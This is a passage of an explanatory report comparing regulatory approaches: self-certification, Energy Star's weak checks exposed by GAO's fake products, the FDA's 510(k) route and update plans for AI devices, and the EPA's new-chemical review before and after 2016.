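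Michigan then tried the Massachusetts approach between 2006 and 2008. The *2004 Dry Cleaner ERP Final Report* from the state's environmental agency (MDEQ) describes little improvement on air quality rules but significant improvement on several waste and wastewater rules. Michigan's yearly inspections had covered air pollution but traditionally not waste or wastewater, so certification may help most with rules that inspectors haven't been checking.

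### Missing forms and wrong answers

By July 1999 Massachusetts had issued about 160 notices to dry cleaners and photo processors that had failed to certify, according to EPA. That is about 15% of the roughly 1,100 businesses on its lists, assuming none received two notices. Most of the businesses that received notices responded, so the share that never certified was probably lower.

Filing rates can be much lower when certification is voluntary. In Rhode Island, only 47% of 367 auto body shops sent in a form, even though officials warned that shops that didn't were more likely to be inspected. But MassDEP warns that compulsory programs need a great deal of enforcement just to get businesses to report.

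The forms that do arrive often contain mistakes. In Massachusetts, inspectors agreed with up to 86% of the answers they checked. In Florida, which tried the program with auto repair shops, inspectors found that 74% of sampled shops were breaking at least one rule they had claimed to follow, though none of the violations was serious.

Florida's result sounds far worse partly because it counts shops with at least one wrong answer, while the Massachusetts figure counts individual answers. If a form has 20 questions and each answer has an independent 86% chance of being right, only about 5% of forms would be entirely correct. Mistakes probably cluster in careless shops, which would leave more forms without errors, but the two states could still have had similar error rates.

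Despite these mistakes, the share of Florida shops with no violations rose by 17 percentage points after two rounds of certification. Owners may have learned the rules from the workbook, or fixed problems because an inspector might come. But an official who trusted the forms would have missed at least one violation at about three-quarters of the shops.

Even unreliable certification forms can help officials decide where to look for violations. Massachusetts compared the forms with wastewater test results and found persistent violations at three retail chains with many photo labs. The chains paid a total of $215,000 in penalties.

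### Copies in other states

By 2007, 18 states had started or were developing similar programs, for businesses ranging from gas stations to small animal feedlots. EPA's *Evaluation of Three Environmental Results Programs (ERPs)* (2009) examined voluntary programs for auto body shops in Delaware, Maine and Rhode Island. The states compared random samples of all eligible shops, including those that hadn't certified, so the results don't reflect only the shops that chose to certify. Of 65 indicators, 54 improved, 29 of them by a statistically significant amount, and none got significantly worse.

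Some of the changes were large. In Rhode Island, the share of shops using methylene chloride, a hazardous paint stripper, fell from 33% to 5%. But the environmental benefits that EPA could calculate were small. For example, it estimated that switching to cleaner solvents in Delaware and Maine cut emissions of smog-forming chemicals by about 1% per shop.

EPA (2015) points out that none of the three states tracked a control group of shops outside the program, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. Delaware introduced a new permit for auto body shops at the same time, and Rhode Island tied certification to license renewal. But without the program, two of the states would have inspected very few shops or only responded to complaints, and officials there thought compliance would have stayed low.

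The programs were also hard to keep funded. Delaware and Maine spent between $800 and $2,000 per shop on a single cycle, excluding some staff time. Rhode Island spent $400 to $700 over two cycles, and later cycles should generally cost less because the workbooks and forms already exist. But two of the three states had ended their auto body programs by 2009 because they couldn't find lasting funding. A state that keeps the certification but stops paying for random inspections can no longer tell whether the certification works.

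### Energy Star and the gasoline-powered alarm clock

The EPA and the Department of Energy ran Energy Star together. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 product models. Federal agencies generally had to buy labeled or similarly efficient products, and some buyers could get tax credits or rebates, so a false efficiency claim could be worth a lot of money to a manufacturer.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested how easy it was to get the Energy Star label. In *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO describes setting up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, which gave them access to the logos before they had any approved products.

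The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not answered the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. Real companies contacted two of the fake manufacturers to buy their products.

The best-known product was an 18-inch-tall gasoline-powered alarm clock that the application described as "surprisingly quiet". The investigators submitted it through an online system for electronics and office equipment that referred applications for closer review only if their data looked unusual. The clock's energy figures were plausible, and EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description.

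Products submitted by email to Energy Star's contractors didn't necessarily get much more scrutiny. The investigators claimed their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best similar product on the Energy Star list. Someone emailed to ask whether the figure was right, the investigators replied that it was, and Energy Star approved the dehumidifier. It also approved an "air cleaner" that was shown on the company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

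Graham reports in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that the investigators began with fairly ordinary products and moved on to odder ones once those were approved. The ordinary ones are more worrying, because anyone who read the clock's description could have rejected it, but the refrigerator looked like any other on paper. Officials would have had to test it, or at least ask to see it, to discover that it didn't exist.

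Officials said they had other safeguards, such as testing some products after they went on sale and relying on manufacturers to report rivals that cheated. Competitors sometimes caught problems. After they complained about how LG tested some of its refrigerators, the Department of Energy eventually ordered LG to remove the label from some models, which led to a court dispute. Officials also hoped that the threat of prosecution for false statements would deter fraud, but some application forms didn't mention it, and those that did cited the wrong part of the US Code.

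GAO didn't test these later safeguards. It found that a dishonest company could easily get the label, but it didn't measure how many real products used more energy than their makers claimed.

The agencies were already planning to tighten the rules. Under an EPA plan from December 2009, approved laboratories and trade organizations would test most types of products before Energy Star certified them. Third-party certification became the norm in 2011. Outside testing adds a laboratory fee and a wait, so a manufacturer can no longer expect to get a new monitor approved in half an hour. It's hard to tell how far the change reduced false claims, because EPA's earlier tests of products on sale covered only high-volume ones, so there is no program-wide failure rate from before 2011 to compare with later rates.

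### What the two programs suggest about checking

The Massachusetts and Energy Star results measure different things. Massachusetts checked more than Energy Star did, and its inspectors found that ordinary businesses' behavior improved. GAO tested whether a determined fraudster could get approval from Energy Star, which checked little and approved fake products. Nobody tested Massachusetts with a fake dry cleaner, and a carefully completed form might well have been accepted there too.

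The incentives were also different. A dry cleaner has to certify, and a false answer mostly saves it some work. An appliance maker can use the label to win customers, so it has more to gain by exaggerating, but it also has a brand to protect and competitors that can test its products in their own laboratories. Massachusetts gave its businesses workbooks and training as well as inspections, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. A state could find out by giving every business the same workbook, telling a randomly chosen half to expect more inspections, and later checking a sample from each half.

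GAO's test also provides more direct evidence, because the same fake companies faced different rules for different products. Energy Star approved 14 of the 16 products that needed no outside verification and rejected none. Of the four that did need it, Energy Star rejected two, approved one and left one unanswered. The sample is small, but the reasons for the decisions are informative. Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan after officials contacted the testing organization and learned that it had never tested the fan. The one product approved was the air cleaner with the feather duster. Its maker was supposed to provide a file number from a safety laboratory but left the space blank, and officials accepted an email saying that the product met the standard.

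## Medical devices: the FDA's 510(k) route and pre-approved AI updates

Energy Star approved fake products partly because officials hardly looked at the applications. Under the FDA's 510(k) route, reviewers examine each application, and a company can't sell its device until they clear it. But they mostly compare the device with an older one, its predicate, and possibly nobody has tested either in patients. For AI devices, the FDA can now also approve certain future changes in advance. The company can then release such an update once it passes agreed tests, which is much closer to self-executing approval than the 510(k) route is.

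### Device classes and predicates

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018), a blog post that quotes a New England Journal of Medicine article at length, gives an example of each: toothbrushes (class I), infusion pumps (class II) and metal-on-metal hips (class III). Companies can sell most class I devices without review. Most class II devices need clearance. Class III devices are supposed to need full premarket approval, which requires clinical data.

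When deciding whether to clear a new device, reviewers compare its performance with its predicate's and usually don't require clinical data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2012). The maker of a new infusion pump could do much of the testing on a laboratory bench, by measuring how accurately its pump and the predicate deliver fluid.

A new device with no predicate goes into class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. Its maker can ask the FDA to put it in a lower class through a "De Novo" request, and if the FDA agrees, later devices can use it as their predicate. Few companies do this. *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities*, from the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, counts 3,238 clearances in 2025, compared with 27 successful De Novo requests and 41 full approvals.

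### How the 90-day notice became a clearance

Congress added section 510(k) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1976. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that Congress wanted to require approval before sale only for the highest-risk devices. The maker of any other new device only had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it. Under this notice-and-wait rule, officials could use the 90 days to object that a device wasn't really like those already on the market.

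Congress ended this arrangement in the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* by changing a definition, though it left the 90-day sentence in place. A new device falls into class III automatically unless it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Since 1990, a device has met that definition only if the FDA "by order has found" that its technology is the same as the existing device's, or that any differences pass the test for safety and effectiveness. Without an order, the device stays in class III and the company needs full approval to sell it, so the company must keep waiting even after the 90 days run out.

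The 1990 law also strengthened checks after sale. It required hospitals and other facilities that use devices to report problems and to send the government a summary twice a year.

### How a hip implant drifted away from its predicates

Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, but their makers avoided full approval for decades. The 1976 law let companies temporarily use the 510(k) route for class III device types that were already on the market. The FDA was supposed to move each type to a lower class or start requiring full approval for it. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work, but in December 2012 the FDA still hadn't dealt with 19 types, including metal-on-metal hips.

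In these implants, a metal ball attached to the thigh bone turns inside a metal cup in the pelvis. DePuy Orthopaedics, part of Johnson & Johnson, got clearance for one, the ASR XL, in July 2008. The company told the FDA that "a modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes", according to the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA file, *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*. The new cups were 64 to 70 millimeters across, while those in the earlier ASR system were 44 to 62. The company submitted no clinical data.

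DePuy had made larger changes one step earlier, with the original ASR. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) for that device lists as predicates the company's own Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups, a hip system from its rival Wright Medical, and an older set of heads and connecting sleeves. DePuy compared the ASR with Pinnacle's cup liners, but Innolitics' *DePuy ASR Modular Acetabular Cup System* shows that the ASR cup was a single piece with no separate liner. DePuy submitted no clinical data for this device either.

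The FDA received the original ASR's file in March 2004 and cleared it 17 months later, according to its public database entry, *DePuy ASR Modular Acetabular Cup System*. The review took that long even without clinical data, so a long review doesn't necessarily mean that anyone examined evidence from patients.

The journal article quoted in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* traces the ASR XL through 95 devices, including 52 different cup components, over more than five decades. A company can also cite several predicates, taking the cup from one and the head from another. Surgeons might never have used those parts together, even if they had used each one safely.

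Two months after the FDA cleared the ASR XL, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing an unusually high share of these hips. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of these hips needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide the same year.

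A clinical trial of moderate size might well have revealed the problem. If the repeat operations were spread evenly over five years, a trial of 300 patients would have included about 16 in the first two years, compared with about four for typical hip replacements. If most failures came later, the company would have needed a longer trial. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal hips.

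Surgical meshes, which support weakened tissue, also have long chains of predicates. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited only one predicate directly but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. The true numbers are higher, because the records didn't identify a device's predicates in 128 cases.

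Small differences can add up along such a chain. If each device may be 10% stiffer than its predicate, the seventh device after the original can be almost twice as stiff as the original (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Reviewers compare a new device with the predicates it cites, so they may never consider the total change. Researchers call this "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, attributes it partly to the lack of clear official definitions for terms such as "intended use", which lets companies interpret them loosely.

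### How long decisions take

FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives these averages, by the fiscal year in which the company filed. "Company days" are those the company spent answering questions:

| Year filed | Route | Agency days | Company days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 510(k) | 75 | 66 | 141 |
| 2023 | Full approval | 169 | 129 | 298 |
| 2024 | 510(k) | 75 | 69 | 144 |
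| 2024 | Full approval | 171 | 149 | 320 |
| 2025, incomplete | 510(k) | 76 | 66 | 141 |
| 2025, incomplete | Full approval | 173 | 67 | 240 |

The figures for full approval leave out the few applications that went to an outside panel of experts. The 2025 averages will probably rise, especially for full approval, because 13 of the 86 applications still had no decision at the end of June 2026.

For companies that filed in 2024, clearance took on average about six months less than full approval, but 510(k) times varied widely. A fifth of the 510(k) decisions took 58 days or less, and another fifth took 243 days or more.

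The FDA's official targets use a different formula and include reviews by accredited outside bodies. By that measure, 510(k) decisions on 2024 filings took an average of 139 days, up from 127 a year earlier and over the target of 124, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Full approval took 302 days for 2023 filings, against a target of 290. Yet the agency made 99% of its 2024 510(k) decisions within its goal of 90 FDA days.

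These figures also leave out the period before filing, when the 510(k) route may save the most time. A company seeking full approval usually has to run a clinical trial first, which can take years. Some of the difference would exist under any rule, though, as with the wetlands permits.

Clearance isn't guaranteed either. The FDA cleared 95% of the 2024 filings it decided on, but companies withdrew hundreds of others or let them lapse. Counting those, it cleared 83% of the filings it accepted for review. Some companies probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, so the 95% figure makes the route look easier than it is.

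Staff cuts at the FDA in 2025 don't seem to have reduced its output so far. MedTech Dive reports that the device center authorized 124 novel devices that year, up from 120 in 2024, while receiving about 5% more submissions.

### What recalls say about clearance

The best-known criticism of the 510(k) route's safety record comes from *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011). The paper examined how each device had reached the market in the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty (71%) had come through the 510(k) route, 21 (19%) had full approval and 8 (7%) were exempt from review.

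The 71% is cleared devices' share of serious recalls, not their failure rate, and almost all reviewed devices are cleared devices. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* puts their share of reviewed devices at 98%, with about 2% going through full approval or a related route for rare conditions. If cleared and fully approved devices were equally likely to have a serious recall, cleared devices would have made up about 98% of the recalls from those two routes. Using these rough shares, fully approved devices had about 13 times as many serious recalls per device as cleared devices. This may be mostly because the riskiest devices need full approval, which may also explain most of the smaller gap that Dubin and colleagues found.

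FDA spokeswoman Karen Riley made a similar point, saying that even one recall was too many but that people should keep the 80 in perspective, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* counts 48,402 clearances between 1996 and 2009. That is about one recall for every 600 clearances, although the periods don't match exactly.

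Zuckerman and colleagues' stronger argument was that some devices took the wrong route. They found that 12% of the cleared devices in their sample, about ten, should have gone through full approval because companies marketed them for risky or life-sustaining uses. A low average failure rate doesn't refute this, because the FDA could clear thousands of thermometers without trouble and still be wrong to clear a heart device without a trial.

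Counting only the most serious recalls can also miss important failures. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System* (2011) shows that the agency rated the hip recall class 2, below the most serious category, so a study limited to class 1 recalls would leave it out despite the repeat operations.

The Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, reviewed the route at the FDA's request in 2011. It concluded that a process based on comparing new devices with older ones can't determine whether the new ones are safe and effective. It recommended that Congress replace the 510(k) route with one that checked devices both before and after sale. But it found too little information to judge how well cleared devices had performed, and it didn't claim that most of them were dangerous.

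The FDA rejected the idea of abolishing the 510(k) route. AdvaMed, the main US device industry group, objected that the report's proposal would replace the existing system with an untested one that nobody had yet specified. Shapiro, a lawyer who specializes in FDA rules, defends comparison with a predicate as the right approach for most devices. This argument is convincing where each change is small and a laboratory test can detect the likely problems, such as a new pump delivering the wrong dose. It is much weaker for a hip implant that may fail only after years of wear inside the body.

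Two studies published in JAMA in January 2023 found a link between recalls of predicates and later recalls of the devices that relied on them. Kadakia and colleagues examined devices with class 1 recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of those with identifiable predicates, 44% had relied on at least one that also had a class 1 recall. They also found that devices with recalled predicates were about 6.4 times as likely to have a class 1 recall later. Everhart and colleagues followed about 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which companies recalled about 11%.

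The 44% figure applies only to devices that later had serious recalls, not to all new devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate. Devices that do so may be recalled more often because they inherit design faults, or because some kinds of device, such as ventilators, fail more often in every generation.

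A recalled device may still be a sensible predicate, for example if a pump's battery overheated and the next model has a safer one. But the law also lets a company use a predicate after a voluntary recall even if nobody has fixed the fault, unless the FDA has formally removed the device from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. In September 2023 the FDA published draft guidance advising companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, but companies don't have to follow guidance.

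### AI devices

By the end of 2025 the FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,430 entries, and 1,376 of them (96%) had come through the 510(k) route. These figures come from a July 2026 study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and about three-quarters of them are for radiology.

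Radiology software often suits the 510(k) route. For example, a company with a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans can name an earlier program with the same purpose. It can then test its own program on stored scans, without waiting for new patients, and compare the results with what radiologists found.

A test on stored scans can miss problems that arise in a hospital. The program might catch 95% of bleeds in the test but do worse on images from a different scanner. Radiologists might also look less carefully at scans it doesn't flag. To find out whether patients benefit, someone would have to study the program in use, ideally by comparing patients whose doctors had it with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

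Companies often provide less evidence than that. RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes a study by Siontis and colleagues of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. For almost a quarter of the devices, companies stated in their summaries that they had done no clinical performance study. They may have tested these products in other ways, and public summaries sometimes omit tests, but doctors can't assess evidence that companies don't disclose.

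A study in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025 linked recalls of AI devices with a lack of reported clinical validation. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices authorized through November 2024 with FDA recall records. They found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (about 6%). Most of the problems were wrong diagnoses or measurements, and the next most common was software that stopped working or ran slowly. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

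The early recalls are worrying, but the 43% partly reflects how new the devices are. A device authorized in 2023 hadn't reached its fourth year by the end of 2024, so late recalls are missing from the data. It would be fairer to follow every device for the same length of time and count how many had a recall in the first year.

The link between recalls and a lack of clinical validation has a similar weakness. If most AI devices lack validation, most recalled ones will too, even if validation makes no difference. Companies also choose which products to test. A small firm with one cautiously designed product and a large firm with dozens of widely used ones may differ in both their testing and their recalls. Companies can often resolve a software recall with a patch, so a count that treats it the same as a hip implant recall is a poor measure of harm to patients.

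### Approving updates in advance

A company can improve an AI model after launch by training it on new data, but the 510(k) route was designed for devices that change slowly. A company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It decides for itself whether a change meets that threshold and records its reasons. Clearance takes 141 days on average, so a company releasing such an update every three months would have overlapping applications under review.

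In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The agency had already authorized one in 2020, for software that guides people taking ultrasound images of the heart. Companies can submit plans for many kinds of device, but in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance specifically for AI. Under the guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

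The triage chatbot can show how this might work. Suppose the FDA clears the first version along with a plan that lets the developer retrain the chatbot on new conversations every three months. The developer can't use the plan to add children as users or give the chatbot a new purpose. It tests each new version on 2,000 past cases that it keeps separate from the training data, of which 400 were emergencies. Two conditions apply:

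- The developer must be reasonably confident that the chatbot catches at least 92% of emergencies. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the test, has to be 92% or higher.
- The chatbot may tell no more than 10% of the other 1,600 patients to call an ambulance. Without this condition, it could pass by sending everyone to the hospital.

If *p* is the share of emergencies caught and *n* is the number tested, the lower end of the interval is roughly *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A new version that catches 384 of the 400 emergencies scores 96%, with a lower end of about 94%. If it also tells 130 of the other patients, about 8%, to call an ambulance, the developer can release it that day. Another version catches 376 emergencies, or 94%, but its lower end is 91.7%, so the developer has to keep the old version or apply for a new clearance.

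In effect, this is a permit by rule written for a single product. The FDA has checked the threshold, but the developer runs the test and judges the result. Officials might look at the records during an inspection, but they don't have to see them before patients use the update. The Massachusetts dry cleaners also judged themselves against clear standards, and state inspectors still found mistakes on their forms.

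If the plan had instead allowed each version to catch up to one percentage point fewer emergencies than the one before, the chatbot could have fallen from 96% to 88% after eight updates, or two years, without failing a test. Chains of predicates can drift in the same way, but here it could happen much faster. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the version the FDA originally cleared, prevents this drift.

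Congress partly guarded against drift from one product to the next. A company that cites a device with a plan as its predicate must use the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan, so it can't build on an updated version that no official has reviewed. But each new device can still differ slightly from its predicate, and those differences can add up over successive clearances.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. A version that really catches only 92% of emergencies has about a 4% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer tries 20 such versions, and their results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same 2,000 cases also lets the developer gradually tune the chatbot to the test. A good plan would limit the number of attempts and add new cases, including some from hospitals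 that weren't in the first test.

The cases can also go out of date. If a clinic starts treating many more elderly patients, they may describe symptoms that were rare in the original 400 emergencies. The chatbot could pass every scheduled test and still get worse in practice. The FDA can require a company to notify it if a device stops working as intended under the plan, but the company can only do so if it notices the problem.

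The FDA's database has a field for such plans, so people can count how often the FDA authorizes them. The entry for the original ASR hip, for example, is marked "No". But the field doesn't record which updates a company has made, how many failed their tests or whether patients fared better or worse afterwards. To find out whether the plans work, an agency would need companies to report at least the test results for each update, and would have to rerun some of the tests itself.

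### Why the Pre-Cert pilot ended

The FDA had earlier considered approving software companies instead of reviewing each product in detail. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche, for its Software Precertification ("Pre-Cert") pilot. It wanted to assess how well a company handled areas such as patient safety, software testing and cybersecurity. A company that did well might later be able to sell lower-risk software without a review, or get a shorter review for riskier products. It would also have to monitor how its software performed after launch.

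The idea had some appeal because software companies release updates often, and a company's testing habits affect all of them. But a company with good practices can still make a faulty product. Apple, for example, could have excellent security and still release a heart monitor that misses an irregular rhythm in some patients, and assessing the company without testing the monitor wouldn't reveal the problem.

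The pilot ended in September 2022, mainly because the FDA lacked the legal power to put the idea into practice. The statute requires decisions about devices, so the agency couldn't let a participating company skip the usual routes just because it had a good record. Several Democratic senators had already questioned the FDA's authority to run such a program in 2018. The agency also had few suitable products to test the approach on, which made it hard to learn whether precertified companies produced safer software. In its final report, the FDA concluded that it would need new legislation to go further. Three months later, Congress authorized the change control plans, which still require the FDA to review each product first.

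## New chemicals: the US rule before and after 2016

Congress replaced notice and wait with clearance for medical devices in 1990, and in 2016 it made a similar change for industrial chemicals. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency stepped in. Now it has to wait until the EPA makes a finding about the chemical's risk. The EPA has run both systems and published figures on each, so we can compare the results.

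### Ninety days' notice

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers the chemicals in products such as paints, plastics and household cleaners, but not drugs, pesticides or food. Under the original law, a company had to send the EPA a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days before it started production. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the company used the notice to identify the chemical, describe the production process, and estimate how much it would produce, how the chemical would be used and how much of it might reach workers or the environment. The company also had to submit any test results it already had.

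But a company didn't have to test anything. The EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data, and that only about 15% included data on health or safety. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year, far longer than the 90-day wait. A company that did run a test also had to disclose any bad results. Under a rule like this, the triage chatbot's developer might choose not to test how many heart attacks the chatbot misses.

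EPA scientists filled the gaps with models that predict a chemical's toxicity from similar molecules. The models' accuracy varied. When PPG Industries checked them against test results for polymers in 2001, they predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about algae growth in about a quarter of cases. The EPA believed its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard, but it had only limited studies to support this.

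Officials also couldn't block a chemical just because data were missing. Besides the missing data, they had to find that it might present an unreasonable risk, or that the company would make a lot of it and substantial amounts would reach people or the environment. If they did nothing, the company could start once the 90 days were up.

The company's estimates generally didn't bind it either. It could tell the EPA it would make five tons a year for use in sealed machinery, then make 500 tons for household cleaners without filing again. The EPA could prevent this with a "significant new use rule", which requires another notice before anyone uses the chemical in a specified new way. But by 2005 it had issued such rules for only about 570 of the 32,000 chemicals companies had submitted. A permit by rule would at least have set binding limits on the company.

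### How often the EPA stepped in

Before the 2016 amendments, EPA made a risk determination on only about 20% of submissions, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review and let the chemicals go to market.

Even a full review often ended without restrictions. GAO found that the EPA's reviews had led to action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals, or about 11%. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after officials indicated they planned to impose controls. The EPA issued orders on over 1,200 chemicals, which typically required protection for workers or toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume. In 1984 it restricted four chemicals used in metalworking fluids, because adding nitrites to them produced a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

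The EPA seems to have become more active in the last years of the old system. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 premanufacture notices from 1979 onward. Orders, new use rules and withdrawals under pressure add up to about 13% of that total, assuming no overlap. For fiscal years 2013 to 2015, the same sum gives 35%. That figure may be too high, because some of those new use rules probably concerned older notices. Still, the long-run average understates how active the EPA was by the end.

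### A finding on every chemical

In June 2016 the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act ended approval by silence. The EPA now has to make a formal determination on every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can start production. If the EPA finds that there is or may be such a risk, that it lacks the information to judge, or that production and exposure will be substantial, it has to issue an order. The order can restrict the chemical, require tests before the company sells it, or ban it.

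The 90-day period is still in the law, and the EPA can extend it to 180 days, but a company can no longer start manufacturing a new chemical just because the agency has missed the deadline. Missing data, which used to make it harder for the EPA to intervene, are now a reason for it to restrict the chemical.

The agency applied the new requirement to notices already pending and restarted more than 330 reviews. By January 2017 about 600 submissions were waiting, according to the law-firm note *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*.

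### Late decisions and changing outcomes

GAO reported in February 2023 that the EPA had typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time in reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. National Law Review counts 1,163 reviews and reports that between 53% and 90% of them took 181 days or more, a range that probably reflects different years. These figures leave out unfinished reviews, and the 90 days start only when the EPA accepts a notice as complete. One manufacturer told GAO that it spent six weeks dealing with errors in the EPA's online filing system before its 90 days began.

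The EPA's figures also show how its decisions changed from one fiscal year to the next:

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Allowed without restrictions | Restricted or blocked | Withdrawn | Share of determinations without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 80 | 277 | 128 | 22% |
| 2018 | 413 | 42 | 151 | 69 | 22% |
| 2019 | 202 | 267 | 81 | 54 | 77% |
| 2020 | 194 | 177 | 93 | 49 | 66% |
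| 2021 | 237 | 79 | 57 | 48 | 58% |
| 2022 | 229 | 34 | 83 | 30 | 29% |
| 2023 | 200 | 20 | 86 | 39 | 19% |
| 2024 | 192 | 40 | 142 | 34 | 22% |

From June 2016 to April 2025, the EPA restricted or blocked 57% of the chemicals on which it made a determination. The share it allowed without restrictions rose from 22% to 77% in a single year and later fell to 19%, all under the same statute. Differences among the chemicals may explain some of these swings, but the EPA's reading of the law probably explains more, so an agency that has to sign off on every product can still be lenient or strict.

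Both sides can also challenge a formal decision in court. In 2024, a federal appeals court threw out nine of the ten orders in the EPA's strictest category. In August 2026, two nonprofits sued over the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

### The backlog in 2026

The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, reports that the number of notices under review rose from 204 in January 2021 to 361 in June 2023. By mid-2026 there were 453, and 416 of them (92%) had passed the deadline, according to the council's tracker. In January, 307 had been waiting at least a year.

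Slow cases stay in the pending count longer than quick ones, so the 92% figure can't be read as the share of all notices that end up late. If the EPA decided half of its cases in two months and half in two years, about 81% of those pending on any given day would be past 90 days. The figures for completed reviews don't have this problem, and they also show that most decisions are late.

For about a third of the 427 notices pending in April 2025, the EPA was waiting for the company. Companies still had to sign an order in 81 cases and provide more information in 55.

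Clear signs of improvement are hard to find. In its comments on GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), the EPA said it had completed 56 risk assessments in December 2024, up from 32 in November. But the agency's statistics show that 35 of the 56 were reworked versions of earlier assessments and only seven were initial assessments of notices.

Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that works for chemical companies, counts 135 completed cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 a year earlier. It sees promise in the 18 notices that the EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025, which took less than six months on average, compared with multiple years for reviews in general. But no notice received and decided in the same fiscal year could have taken more than 12 months. The average leaves out that year's slower reviews, which were still pending, so it is weak evidence that reviews are getting faster.

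Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the backlog, including applications for exemptions, fell from 584 in January to 571 on June 1. The law firm thinks rule changes from December 2024 may reduce delays but expects the EPA to keep missing its deadlines for the rest of 2026.

### Who is to blame for the delay

Industry mostly blames vague legal terms and the way the EPA applies them. Richard Engler, a chemist at Bergeson & Campbell, testified to the Senate in March 2026 for the Coalition for Chemical Innovation. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, he said that unclear terms such as "may present unreasonable risk" had led the EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, including some mild enough for the agency's list of safer ingredients. His claim fits the recent figures but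 not those for 2019, when the EPA allowed 77% without restrictions.

Delay can also be bad for safety. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979, and by 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of them. If a safer replacement waits two years for approval, customers keep using the older chemical. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays and six said the review process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO didn't check all their statements, and the sample was too small to represent the industry.

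Environmental groups objected to the old rule because it let companies sell chemicals without providing any data on their effects. They blame the delays since 2016 on a lack of staff and poor information from companies. In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*, Bennett of the advocacy group PEER says only 36 scientists were handling all the requests, sometimes with little more than a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study.

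GAO put more emphasis on management, finding that the EPA's new chemicals division didn't follow seven of 13 key management practices and had no systematic process for managing its performance. The EPA agreed with GAO's recommendations but warned that progress might be limited without significantly more resources. These explanations are compatible, since a badly organized office with too few scientists would struggle even if every company sent good data.

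### Why the comparison is difficult

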